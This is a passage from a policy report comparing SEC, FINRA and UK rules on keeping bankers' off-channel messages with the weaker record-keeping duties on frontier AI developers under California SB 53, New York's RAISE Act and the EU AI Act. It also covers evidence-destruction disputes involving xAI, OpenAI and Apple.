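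The opinion does not say how much less would be enough. Choe and Patrone warn that any decision to move a conversation off-channel could perhaps count as aiding and abetting, even if the sender was not trying to evade record-keeping. Their concern is reasonable, because thousands of bankers knew that their firms banned business texts and presumably knew that nobody was archiving them. The Arete representatives differ from those bankers because they allegedly tried to hide from their own firm. A judge who cared mainly about that attempt would let off a banker who merely answered a client's text, but one who cared only about what the sender knew might not.

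The judge did dismiss the SEC's related theory that two of the representatives committed securities fraud by using off-channel messages to hide what they were doing. Under this ruling, a broker who texts in secret can be liable for the firm's missing records, but the secret texting is not in itself a fraud on investors.

The rest of the case is going ahead, including claims against the former general counsel, according to *Arete Wealth, GC Can't Slip SEC Claims In Offering Fraud Suit* (Perera, 2026). No later ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The SEC could still settle or drop the case, since under Atkins it has dropped cryptocurrency cases even after judges accepted its legal arguments.

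About six weeks after the ruling, the SEC published a statement on its past enforcement that is hard to reconcile with that ruling. The statement grouped the 95 off-channel cases with 13 others about cryptocurrency firms and the definition of a dealer. According to Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025*, the SEC said that together the cases reflected "a misinterpretation of the federal securities laws" and a misallocation of resources. The complaint about resources is a matter of judgment. But the SEC did not say which of the 108 cases rested on a misinterpretation or what it was, and a judge had just accepted the agency's reading of Rule 17a-4 in a case it had chosen to continue.

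Nobody has tested the CFTC's cases in the same way, although two of its commissioners raised similar objections in 2024. Summer Mersinger dissented from a settlement with a small futures firm because she feared it sent the message that "everything is a business record" (Mersinger, 2024, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement With Piper Sandler*). Caroline Pham went further in a statement on the CFTC website, writing that the agency had "no evidence" that the firm in question had broken the CFTC's own rules and accusing the agency of "double-dipping" on violations that were the SEC's to pursue.

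Pham's objection has some merit. The CFTC's rule covers messages that lead to trades in futures and similar products, so a banker's unarchived text about a stock offering would not break it. The CFTC did find that JPMorgan and the other big swap dealers were missing messages about the business it regulates. The objection is more plausible for small firms whose futures business was a sideline, but those firms settled too, so no judge reviewed the evidence.

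### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The SEC has announced no off-channel sweep since January 2025. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, it obtained $343 million in civil penalties from all its cases, according to the SEC (2026). That is less than the $392.75 million it collected from 26 firms over texting in August 2024. The agency says it now concentrates on serious violations such as fraud, market manipulation and insider trading.

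Critics of the new approach point to the SEC's history. Hodgkins argues in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that for decades the agency enforced preventive rules as well as the law against fraud. The e-mail fines of 2002 are an example. Record-keeping rules are preventive almost by definition. If the agency waits for evidence of fraud before enforcing them, the messages containing that evidence may not have been kept.

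A new sweep is unlikely while the present commissioners are in charge. Peirce resigned in October 2026, leaving Atkins and Uyeda as the only members, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026). Both have criticized the campaign. Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the SEC's rulemaking agenda includes possible changes to brokers' record-keeping, but for now brokers have to keep the same messages as before.

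FINRA still enforces the rules. In January 2026 it fined the brokerage Benjamin F. Edwards $750,000 for an off-channel violation. The case number begins with 2022, which suggests that FINRA opened the case that year. The fine is therefore only weak evidence of what FINRA would choose to investigate today. Still, FINRA could have dropped the case, and it has said it will keep examining members' record-keeping. In *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC's "Back to Basics" Era* (December 2026), written mainly for brokerage firms and their staff, the lawyer Carrie Wingfield advised brokers not to mistake the SEC's new priorities for a change in what regulators care about. An investment adviser that is not also a broker has less to worry about, because FINRA has no authority over it.

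Pham, who had dissented at the CFTC, later became its acting chairman. She still held that post in September 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2025). The few off-channel cases the agency brought under her ended in much smaller fines, but its rules on keeping messages about trades remain in force.

If a broker stopped archiving texts now, the SEC under different leadership could still fine it in 2030 for messages it failed to keep in 2026, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. The SEC could also cite the Arete ruling, which it won under Atkins.

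## What the retention rules cost and achieve, and proposals to narrow them

Now that the SEC's sweeps are over, the trade associations for brokers and fund managers have asked the agency to narrow the retention rules. The case for narrowing them depends partly on whether the fines changed how bankers behave and how much compliance costs firms. A British review of eleven banks has some useful figures on conduct, but it does not answer the most important questions.

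### Whether conduct changed

The UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms behave, surveyed eleven wholesale banks (banks that serve companies and large investors) for its *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025). It reported that all eleven had improved their controls over the previous two years. Some had issued brightly colored work phones that were easy to recognize on a trading floor. Two looked for employees who used the approved apps much less than their peers, since those employees might be communicating elsewhere.

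The banks were still finding breaches of their own policies. Eight banks together reported 178 in the preceding twelve months, with three of them accounting for 131, and another three banks reported none. Directors and more senior staff were involved in 41% of the breaches, so the problem JPMorgan admitted to in 2021, supervisors ignoring their own ban, persisted in London.

These figures cannot show whether fines work. The FCA had no earlier count to compare them with, relied on what the banks told it and did not inspect anyone's phone. As it warned, a high count may mean that a bank is good at detecting breaches, and the banks that reported none may not have looked hard. A breach of a bank's policy also did not necessarily break the FCA's rules. The FCA has preferred supervision to large-scale enforcement, as the law firm Macfarlanes noted, so the review is at best an indirect test of the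 American approach.

The American settlements provide only limited evidence about whether fines deter off-channel messaging. Qatalyst's leaders kept texting after the JPMorgan case, so that fine evidently did not deter them. But a firm that was scared into fixing the problem in 2022 would never have appeared in a settlement, so nobody can tell from the settlements how many firms did this.

A better test would compare samples of employees' phones at fined firms and at similar firms that were not fined, before and after the fines. Surveys of compliance officers are a poor substitute. Companies that sell archiving software fund some of these surveys and have an interest in alarming results. FINRA's annual oversight reports describe the failures its examiners find but do not give the share of firms that had them.

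It is even harder to tell whether people who stopped texting started talking instead. British rules reduce the temptation to switch by requiring firms to record relevant phone calls as well as messages, while Rule 17a-4(b)(4) does not cover most calls. The FCA's review gives no count of calls or meetings. If a banker switched from WhatsApp to the telephone, the number of unapproved texts would fall, which would look like success even though an investigator would have less to read than before.

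The evidence on whether investors were harmed is no better. The SEC's present leaders say the off-channel cases identified no direct harm, and its earlier leaders would surely have publicized any they had found. But the charges did not depend on what the messages said, so nobody had to look for harm. The lack of proof is therefore weak evidence that the missing messages were harmless.

### What compliance costs

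The SEC has to estimate how much paperwork its rules create. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) estimates that the average broker-dealer spends 254 hours a year preserving records under Rule 17a-4, plus about $5,000 on storage. At the agency's assumed rate of $78 an hour for a compliance clerk, the total is about $24,800 a year.

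The same notice gives a total of 4.77 million hours a year for the whole industry, but that figure would be misleading in an argument about texting. About 3.93 million of those hours come from a different paragraph of the rule, on account records for retail customers. The 254 hours per firm add up to about 838,000 hours, and they cover bank statements and canceled checks as well as messages. The SEC gives no separate estimate for keeping messages.

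The SEC's dollar total is unusable. The SEC calculates $699 million from 9.98 million hours at $78 an hour, but that would be $779 million. At the same rate, the 4.77 million hours would cost about $372 million.

The estimate of 254 hours also predates the fines. The SEC (2019) used the same number two years before the JPMorgan settlement, so it evidently leaves out what firms have since spent on phones and archives. It is also an average over 3,298 brokers, many of them tiny, which makes it a poor guide to a large bank's costs. By that estimate, an $8 million fine would have paid for the average firm's compliance for more than 300 years. For investment advisers, the SEC's estimate is about 185 hours a year, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Advisers Hoarding Records for Five More Years* (2026), which also covers all the records the rule requires.

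A firm that archives its messages usually has to monitor them too, which takes staff. Banks in the FCA review searched messages for suspicious terms, including emojis and phrases that suggest a conversation is about to move to another app. Some were exploring AI to filter out false alarms. Banks also had problems with outside vendors, including outages, late or missing recordings and, in one case, a largely inaccurate transcription service. A firm can therefore pay for an archive and still lose messages, for which it remains responsible under British rules.

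Most of the eleven banks also paid for work phones for staff who deal with clients, although the FCA does not require it. This intrudes less on employees' privacy than capturing messages from their own phones, but the bank still misses the exchange when a client texts the banker's personal number and the banker answers.

### SIFMA's draft rules

On October 15, 2025, SIFMA sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins replacement text for the retention rules. SIFMA argued that firms must communicate on the channels their customers use and that the current rules disadvantage them against competitors with lighter duties. The table compares the main parts of SIFMA's draft with the current rules.

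| | Current rules | SIFMA's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Brokers: "business as such". Advisers: four listed subjects | Brokers: messages that "relate substantively" to underwriting, dealing, trading for customers or security-based swaps. Advisers: much the same four subjects, but "substantively" |
| Messages with outsiders | Anyone, if the subject qualifies | Mainly clients, prospective clients and other financial firms |
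| Internal messages | Covered, if the subject qualifies | Brokers: those sent to more than one registered employee. Advisers: those "between multiple" supervised staff |
| Exclusions | Few | Call transcripts, shared documents, data rooms, emoji reactions, logistics |
| A firm that tried but lost messages | In violation | Not in violation if its policies were reasonably designed |
| Period | Three years for brokers, five for advisers | Three years for both |

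SIFMA's replacement for "business as such" would remove most of the doubt about harmless messages. A text about the office lease would plainly fall outside it, and so would "Harlan meeting moved to three". But its list of businesses, which SIFMA took from FINRA's bylaws, does not mention advice on mergers. Moelis, Perella Weinberg and the other advisory banks that the SEC fined could argue that the new wording excluded much of their main work.

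The draft text covers some internal messages, although SIFMA's summary describes the duty as covering "client-facing" ones. For brokers, these internal messages are those sent "to multiple natural persons" who must be registered. If a broker texts two registered colleagues, "I like the Harlan deal at $42 a share," the firm has to keep the text. If the broker sends it to each colleague separately, the firm apparently does not. This is probably the worst flaw in the draft, because people with something to hide tend to discuss it one to one. The adviser version uses "between" instead of "to", so it might cover a conversation between two people.

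The exclusion for shared documents could also be very broad. SIFMA's examples are SharePoint, Jira and Google Docs, but its wording covers any collaborative platform on which people can "edit or view the written text". Read literally, that includes Slack and Microsoft Teams, where many firms' employees now have most of their written conversations. The SEC could fix this by excluding documents but not the chats and comments attached to them.

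Emoji reactions are a smaller problem, but they still matter. If a broker writes "Shall I buy 500 at $42?" and the customer answers with a thumbs-up, the firm would have to keep the question but could discard the answer. The order memorandum would still record a purchase, but the best evidence that the customer agreed would be gone.

The change that matters most to firms is the safe harbor, a provision that protects a firm if it meets stated conditions. Under SIFMA's draft, a broker that "has established and maintained" reasonably designed policies does not violate the rule when messages go missing, and their loss creates no presumption that the policies were inadequate. This addresses the complaint in the Qatalyst dissent that firms had no achievable way to comply.

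The wording is too generous, though. JPMorgan could at least have argued that it had "established and maintained" a policy against business texts, even though its managing directors were sending them. It would easily have failed the stricter test that the Advisers Act already applies to charges of failing to supervise. Under that test, a person escapes liability only by having a suitable system, carrying out the duties under it and having no reasonable cause to believe that others were ignoring it.

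British law is closer to SIFMA's position than the American rules are. Firms there must take "reasonable steps" to prevent employees from using unrecorded channels, and the recording duty does not cover messages about meeting logistics. But SIFMA would exclude most telephone calls.

SIFMA supports a uniform three-year period because many firms are both brokers and advisers, cannot practically separate the two kinds of message, and so keep everything for the longer period. That is a real nuisance, but the SEC could also remove it by choosing five years for everyone. A three-year rule lets firms discard messages while the SEC still has time to sue over their contents. SIFMA's draft for advisers applies the three years to the whole list of books and records, although SIFMA argues in its letter only for shortening the period for communications.

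Its last request concerns cloud storage. A company that stores a broker's records must promise the SEC that it will hand them over if asked. SIFMA says some cloud providers refuse to make this promise because they cannot open their customers' files, and that the SEC has rarely, if ever, used it. The SEC wrote a milder version of the promise for cloud providers in 2022. Dropping the requirement would probably not hinder investigators much, since they can demand the records from the broker.

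SIFMA says its draft would leave firms' duty to supervise their employees unchanged and let firms decide which messages to review and retain for that purpose. Examiners would then have more trouble checking that supervision, because a firm could discard the messages its supervisors were supposed to have read.

### The fund managers' letter

The Investment Adviser Association and the Investment Company Institute, the main associations for investment advisers and for funds, sent the SEC a joint letter on May 1, 2026. They supported SIFMA's idea of a safe harbor but asked that policies be reasonably designed "and implemented", which is a better standard. They also asked for an assurance that an inadvertent violation would not by itself count against the rest of a firm's compliance program, and for guidance on new technologies while the SEC works on the rule.

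The two associations asked for principles, such as that a rule should not favor any particular technology and should concentrate on records of advice, client contact and transactions. They did not draft a rule or propose a retention period. Their most substantial argument is the familiar one that stored messages can be stolen. The Investment Company Institute's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) points out that a firm's clients are among those harmed by such a theft.

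They were less persuasive about internal messages. They complained that advisers have to capture large volumes of "preliminary, deliberative, or duplicative" material that does little for examiners or investors. Duplicates are unnecessary, but deliberative messages are where people give reasons and raise objections, and an investigator who has only the final recommendation may be unable to tell whether the firm believed it.

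### The case for keeping more

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC during nearly all of the sweep, said in September 2022 that record-keeping had been "vital to preserve market integrity" since the 1930s. The FCA says that firms need records to detect misconduct by their own staff, and that records protect firms in disputes with clients.

Some prosecutions support this. In September 2020 a Chicago jury convicted two former Deutsche Bank traders, James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, of wire fraud for placing orders in precious metals futures that they meant to cancel. The prosecutors' evidence included the traders' electronic chats. The trading took place between 2008 and 2013, and prosecutors charged the two men in 2018, so anyone who deleted the chats after three years would have done so long before the indictment.

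Chats also helped expose collusion in currency trading. In November 2014 the CFTC fined five banks more than $1.4 billion and published extracts from private chat rooms where traders at rival banks had shared information about their orders. A full transcript does not guarantee a conviction, however, and in 2018 a New York jury acquitted three traders from one of the best-known chat rooms. Neither case arose under the SEC's rules, which do not cover futures or ordinary currency trades, but both are evidence for keeping traders' conversations in general, including the internal ones that SIFMA would partly exempt.

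Messages that a firm failed to archive can turn up too, as the brokers' texts did in the Arete case, but investigators can't count on that.

Defenders of broad retention can also argue that nobody knows in advance which messages will matter. "Running late, be there at three" has no apparent value until someone asks whether a banker met a company's finance director an hour before buying its shares. This is a good argument against excluding all logistics, but it would also justify keeping every message anyone sends. A reasonable compromise might be to require firms to keep logistical messages with clients and the companies they advise, and to exempt other logistical messages.

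### The SEC chairman's lost texts

In September 2025, the SEC's inspector general reported that the agency had lost the texts on then-Chair Gary Gensler's government phone from October 18, 2022 to September 6, 2023. The SEC was fining firms for losing texts during that period, and it had announced its largest round of fines three weeks before the period began.

The SEC's device-management system wrongly treated Gensler's phone as inactive, and an automatic policy wiped the agency's apps and data from it. The agency's technology staff then erased the texts by resetting the phone to its factory settings without a backup. Gensler had not moved to a private app or set a deletion timer. The inspector general called the errors avoidable.

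Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, was already suing the SEC for records under the Freedom of Information Act. After the inspector general's report, it asked the judge to look into the lost texts and consider remedies. The SEC later paid Coinbase in the records suit. The Freedom of Information Act allows a court to award legal costs to someone who wins access to records, but not to fine the agency. The law on federal records has no equivalent of the penalties that the SEC imposed on banks.

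The industry can cite the episode as a good example of how an organization can lose messages without anyone trying to hide them. It is weaker evidence that compliance is impossible, because a backup would have saved the texts. Even under SIFMA's draft, an organization that kept its chairman's messages in only one place would have had trouble showing that its policies were reasonably designed.

### The October 2026 agenda

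The SEC's rulemaking agenda, published on July 7, 2026, included both of the rules SIFMA wanted changed. Proskauer (2026) lists them as amendments to the adviser record-keeping rule and a clarification of "business as such" for brokers, each with an expected date of October 2026. The SEC classed both as deregulatory, and Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the SEC means to narrow the duties. The SEC might remove the "business as such" test altogether, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026).

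The SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026) describes its contents as the chairman's priorities alone and their timing as uncertain, and Proskauer says most practitioners do not regard the dates as meaningful. The SEC did publish some other items planned for October. Shaw (2026), in *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*, reported an October 2 proposal on how advisers hold client assets. On November 13, the SEC proposed cutting back disclosure of executives' pay, the subject of Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*. No proposal on either record-keeping rule appears to have been published by early December.

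Atkins and Mark Uyeda, the only commissioners left, would both have to support a proposal for it to pass. Both have criticized the sweep, so they probably would. The SEC would then normally have to invite public comments and vote again on a final version, so new rules are unlikely to take effect before well into 2027.

Even then, brokers might have to keep many of the messages that the SEC no longer required, unless FINRA amended its own rule too. That rule requires members to keep internal messages and correspondence relating to their "investment banking or securities business". It uses the three-year period from the SEC's rule but not the phrase "business as such".

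## What AI developers must keep today, and how they communicate

No American law in force appears to require an AI developer to keep the messages in which its staff decide whether a model is safe to release. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to publish documents about their safety work and keep a full copy of anything they black out. The European Union asks for more, including a written account of how a developer decided to release a model, but not the messages. Most of the public evidence about how developers communicate comes from lawsuits between competitors, who have reasons to make one another look bad.

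### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers raised the threshold and dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

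*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, which sets out its rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. The developer must review the framework every year and give a short reason for any material change. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law limits that term to foreseeable and material risks, which in practice means risks of disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

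Developers also use their models internally, sometimes long before releasing them. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

All these duties produce finished documents, and the law's retention period covers only the text that a developer redacts from them. A developer may redact trade secrets and security information before publishing, but it must explain the redaction and keep the redacted text for at least five years, according to Glassman in *California's SB 53*. If a tester objected to a release and the report's author left the objection out, this rule doesn't require the developer to keep a record of it.

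SB 53 requires the framework to describe the general procedure a developer uses to review its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model. But the law doesn't require a record of what happened when staff applied that procedure to a particular model.

Internal messages could still matter a great deal under SB 53, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The best evidence of good faith is usually what people wrote to each other at the time. A developer that deletes its chats might erase evidence in its favor or the only evidence against it.

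New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version had stricter record-keeping rules. It required developers to keep their unredacted safety protocol while the model was deployed and for five years afterward, the National Law Review reported. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* adds that testing records had to be kept for the same period.

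The replacement repealed all of that. The frameworks and transparency reports it requires are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and developers must likewise keep whatever they redact for five years. The section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* include transparency, reporting and violations, but not record-keeping. New York therefore dropped a duty to keep test records before the duty took effect. California had considered a similar retention period, the life of the model plus five years, in an earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which its governor vetoed in 2024.

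New York requires faster incident reporting than California. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's financial regulator, which will run the program, may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It could perhaps use that power to ask for fuller accounts of release decisions, but a rule about keeping chats would be harder to justify under that wording.

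Both states protect employees who report dangers. But an employee who wants to show that managers ignored a warning will often need the messages, and neither state requires the developer to keep them for that purpose.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act were still proposals in early December 2026, so none yet requires a developer to keep anything.

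### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date, so that they can give it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The documentation must cover how they trained and tested the model, the test results, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. Developers of the most capable models must also document serious incidents. A developer based outside the EU must have a representative there, who must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

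In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the act. Its safety chapter comes closer to covering safety deliberations than either American law does. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the code must send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, what could change that judgment, and how it decided to go ahead. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment, though not necessarily in one place, so that it can show the AI Office it followed the code.

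This duty applies even if staff settle everything by talking, as does an American investment adviser's duty to record its reasons for certain decisions. But the developer writes its own account and can leave out arguments it doesn't want on record. The code doesn't require it to keep the chats and e-mails that would let an outsider check the account.

The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed still has to comply with the AI Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

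| Rules | What the developer must write | What it must keep | Messages behind a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, summaries on internal use | Redacted content, for five years | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Redacted content, for five years | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation with test results and reasons for design choices; incident records | Technical documentation, for ten years if the developer is based outside the EU | Not covered |
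| EU code, safety chapter | Safety framework; a report on each model with the reasons for releasing it | Model documentation, for ten years; incident records, for five | Not covered, but the developer must keep track of key decisions |

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco plans to release a model on a Friday. On Tuesday a tester writes in a chat that the model gave her more help with a dangerous virus than its test score suggests. One colleague agrees, and another thinks she misread the results. On Wednesday their manager decides to add a filter and release the model on time. The transparency report gives the score, mentions the filter and calls the remaining risk acceptable, and a week later the chat disappears.

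Under SB 53, the developer has probably met its obligations. If it blacked out the name of the virus in the report, it must keep the name for five years, but it can delete the tester's warning after seven days. Under the European code, it must also explain the decision to the AI Office. A conscientious author would mention the disagreement in that explanation, but the author knows how the argument ended and may well work for the manager who ended it, and so might leave it out.

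If the model later helps someone make the virus, the developer will have to report the incident and stop deleting relevant messages, but the chat will have been deleted long before then.

### OpenAI's accusation against xAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, Texas. Apple had built OpenAI's ChatGPT into the iPhone, and Musk's companies said this illegally shut out competitors such as xAI's chatbot Grok. On February 2, 2026, OpenAI accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026).

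The accusation rests mainly on a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer (CFO), who worked there from April to July 2025. OpenAI's court brief (2026) quotes it at length. The former CFO called disappearing messages "the default way to communicate within the company". He said an investor close to Musk told him to use them as soon as he was hired, and that senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal.

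He also said he and Musk communicated about business only on Signal and XChat, X's own messaging service, and Musk set the messages to auto-delete within a week. Executives used shorter timers for more sensitive information. He said xAI used e-mail much less than any other company he had worked for in 25 years. He did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents for xAI and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was already pending.

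These are all allegations, and the witness now works for OpenAI, which gives him an interest in the outcome. He was also at xAI for only about four months. But he gave his account under oath, and some of it fits what Musk has said in public. Musk recommended Signal to his followers in 2021 and advertised XChat's disappearing messages in June 2025.

OpenAI also cited two earlier cases. In 2022 a Delaware judge concluded that people around Musk had probably let Signal automatically delete relevant messages during his dispute over buying Twitter. In September 2025 a federal court in California said that something had "likely gone significantly wrong" when Musk handed over his text messages.

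The declaration is weakest on motive. The former finance chief said Musk preferred short timers "to ensure that communications were not preserved", but he based this on his own dealings with Musk. Executives hiding evidence would likely set shorter timers for more sensitive messages, but so would executives worried about hackers or about employees leaving for a rival, as he did.

His account concerns xAI's strategy, finances and operations, and how Grok compared with competing chatbots. He doesn't mention decisions about whether a model was safe. If Signal was the default throughout the company, xAI's staff presumably discussed safety on it too, but nobody has offered evidence of this.

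### xAI's answer and the judges' orders

In November 2025, OpenAI asked xAI to admit or deny that its executives and employees used disappearing messages for matters relevant to the case. According to OpenAI, xAI first refused to answer, calling the question irrelevant. On December 31 it replied that it was not currently aware of any such messages and denied the claim on that basis. OpenAI pointed out that nobody would be aware of messages that had already disappeared. The criticism seems fair, since xAI could have asked its executives which apps they used. But xAI's answers are confidential, so the public has only OpenAI's description of them.

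OpenAI wanted the judge to treat xAI as having admitted the point. It also asked the judge to order xAI's executives to stop using disappearing messages for business and to certify that they had stopped. It asked for a neutral specialist to investigate what was missing, and left room to seek harsher penalties later, up to dismissal of xAI's case.

Much depends on when xAI had to start preserving its messages. The earliest date OpenAI proposes is June 10, 2024, when Apple announced the ChatGPT deal and Musk threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies. That date is hard to justify, because people often complain about business deals without planning to sue. OpenAI has a stronger argument for the summer of 2025. A company that sues chooses when to file, and X and xAI filed their case only a month after the finance chief left. If they were already preparing it while he was there, they had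 to keep relevant messages. The earlier lawsuit against OpenAI could also have required xAI to keep some of the same messages.

On May 13, 2026, Magistrate Judge Hal Ray ruled on a separate motion that OpenAI had filed in April. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) required X and xAI to produce relevant e-mails from Musk's accounts at Tesla and SpaceX by June 3. The companies had told Ray they were still producing texts and XChat messages, and they had to finish by the same date. Ray reasoned that when an executive uses another account for a company's business, the company controls that account and has to search it.

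By May 29, X and xAI had produced ten e-mails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and none of his Signal or XChat messages, according to OpenAI's filing quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026). Mass deletion could explain this, but so could the companies being slow and uncooperative.

Judge Mark Pittman, who is in charge of the case, upheld Ray's order in early June, and HNGN's *Judge Denies xAI Bid to Block Access to Musk Emails* (2026) reported the ruling on June 2. Pittman noted that xAI's finance chief had sent financial updates to Musk's SpaceX address, according to 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails*. If the former finance chief sent those emails, they contradict the declaration that he and Musk discussed business only on Signal and XChat, but they may have come from a successor.

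Neither judge decided in these orders whether xAI had destroyed evidence. The orders can make Musk's companies hand over messages that still exist, but can't recover any that a timer deleted. Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*, a running list of news about the case, listed no ruling on the February motion by mid-May, and none appears to have become public since.

In September 2026, X and xAI dropped their claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). The court later refused to let OpenAI see the terms of the settlement with Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. If the remaining claims also settle, the judge may never have to decide whether xAI's messaging broke the rules.

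### Apple's accusation against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 for allegedly stealing trade secrets, according to *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The case centers on Chang Liu, an iPhone engineer who left Apple for OpenAI that January and kept using an Apple laptop.

On August 31 Apple told the court that OpenAI was destroying evidence. It said the laptop showed that Liu had "sent instructions for destroying evidence to an OpenAI colleague who confirmed she would comply", according to Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026). Apple also said that OpenAI had delayed handing over the laptop for weeks.

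OpenAI called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making". It said Liu had opened Apple's files to help former colleagues with their work at Apple, that the files had nothing to do with his job at OpenAI, and that Apple was careless about cutting off departing employees' access. OpenAI's reply, as Claims Journal reported it, did not address the alleged instructions to destroy evidence. The judge was due to hear Apple's request for an immediate order on October 1.

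Apple's claim is narrower than OpenAI's claim against xAI. It concerns what one engineer allegedly told one colleague to do, while OpenAI described a company-wide practice that came from its leaders. But Apple has the better kind of evidence, because it can point to a written message on a laptop that its specialists have examined. The dispute is about hardware designs, not safety decisions.

### Work messages in personal accounts

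Many AI developers are based in California, where a law stops employers from demanding access to employees' personal social media accounts. OpenAI relied on that law in The New York Times's copyright case against it and Microsoft. The newspaper wanted direct messages that employees had sent on X, but OpenAI said it had no control over them because it could not legally ask its staff for access.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this argument, according to the SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan. She held that the law stops employers from demanding passwords and keeping access to private accounts, but does not prevent OpenAI from asking employees for messages they sent for work. Otherwise, she reasoned, California companies could "permanently hide" evidence by putting it in personal accounts.

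No earlier court had decided whether the California law could block such a request in federal court, according to the SDNY Blog. The ruling removes one excuse a developer might give for not collecting work messages from employees' personal accounts, but it doesn't require OpenAI to save those messages before a dispute arises.

### How little is known about safety discussions

Lawsuits between companies rarely bring out safety discussions, because the people who discuss safety usually have little to do with the contracts and designs that companies sue over. In the Texas case, Musk's companies wanted OpenAI to search the files of Jan Leike, who had led its work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI called the request a fishing expedition, and the court refused it because Leike had not worked on the Apple deal and because of when he left the company, 9to5Mac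 reported. The ruling was sensible for a competition case.

One exception came out in Musk's separate lawsuit over OpenAI's founding. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, wrote a 52-page memo accusing its chief executive, Sam Altman, of a pattern of lying. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he sent it to the independent directors using a form of disappearing e-mail because he was afraid it would leak. The board fired Altman soon afterwards, but he was back within days. The memo survived, and lawyers questioned Sutskever about it under oath. It concerned Altman's honesty rather than the safety of a particular model, but it dealt with who should be trusted to run a frontier developer.

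Google, a frontier developer, deleted employees' chats after a day by default until 2023. None of the major developers appears to publish how long it keeps its internal chats now, or whether it treats safety discussions differently.

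## Arguments for and against making AI developers keep their safety deliberations

No lawmaker, developer or research group appears to have proposed that AI developers keep their safety deliberations the way brokers keep their business messages, though a little-known proposal may exist. People have written a good deal about related ideas, such as outside audits of developers and protection for staff who report dangers, and many of their arguments also apply to keeping messages.

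### Proposals that come close

The closest proposal, in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), would have a developer write a record before acting on any important decision. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. It would also name any manager who overrode a warning. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary.

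This is closer to an investment adviser's duty to write down its reasons for certain decisions than to a broker's duty to keep its messages. Rosenbacke and colleagues also ask developers to start voluntarily, with contracts and laws coming later.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers hire outsiders to check whether they follow their own frameworks. In the most thorough version, the reviewers could read staff e-mails and message threads, if the company still had them.

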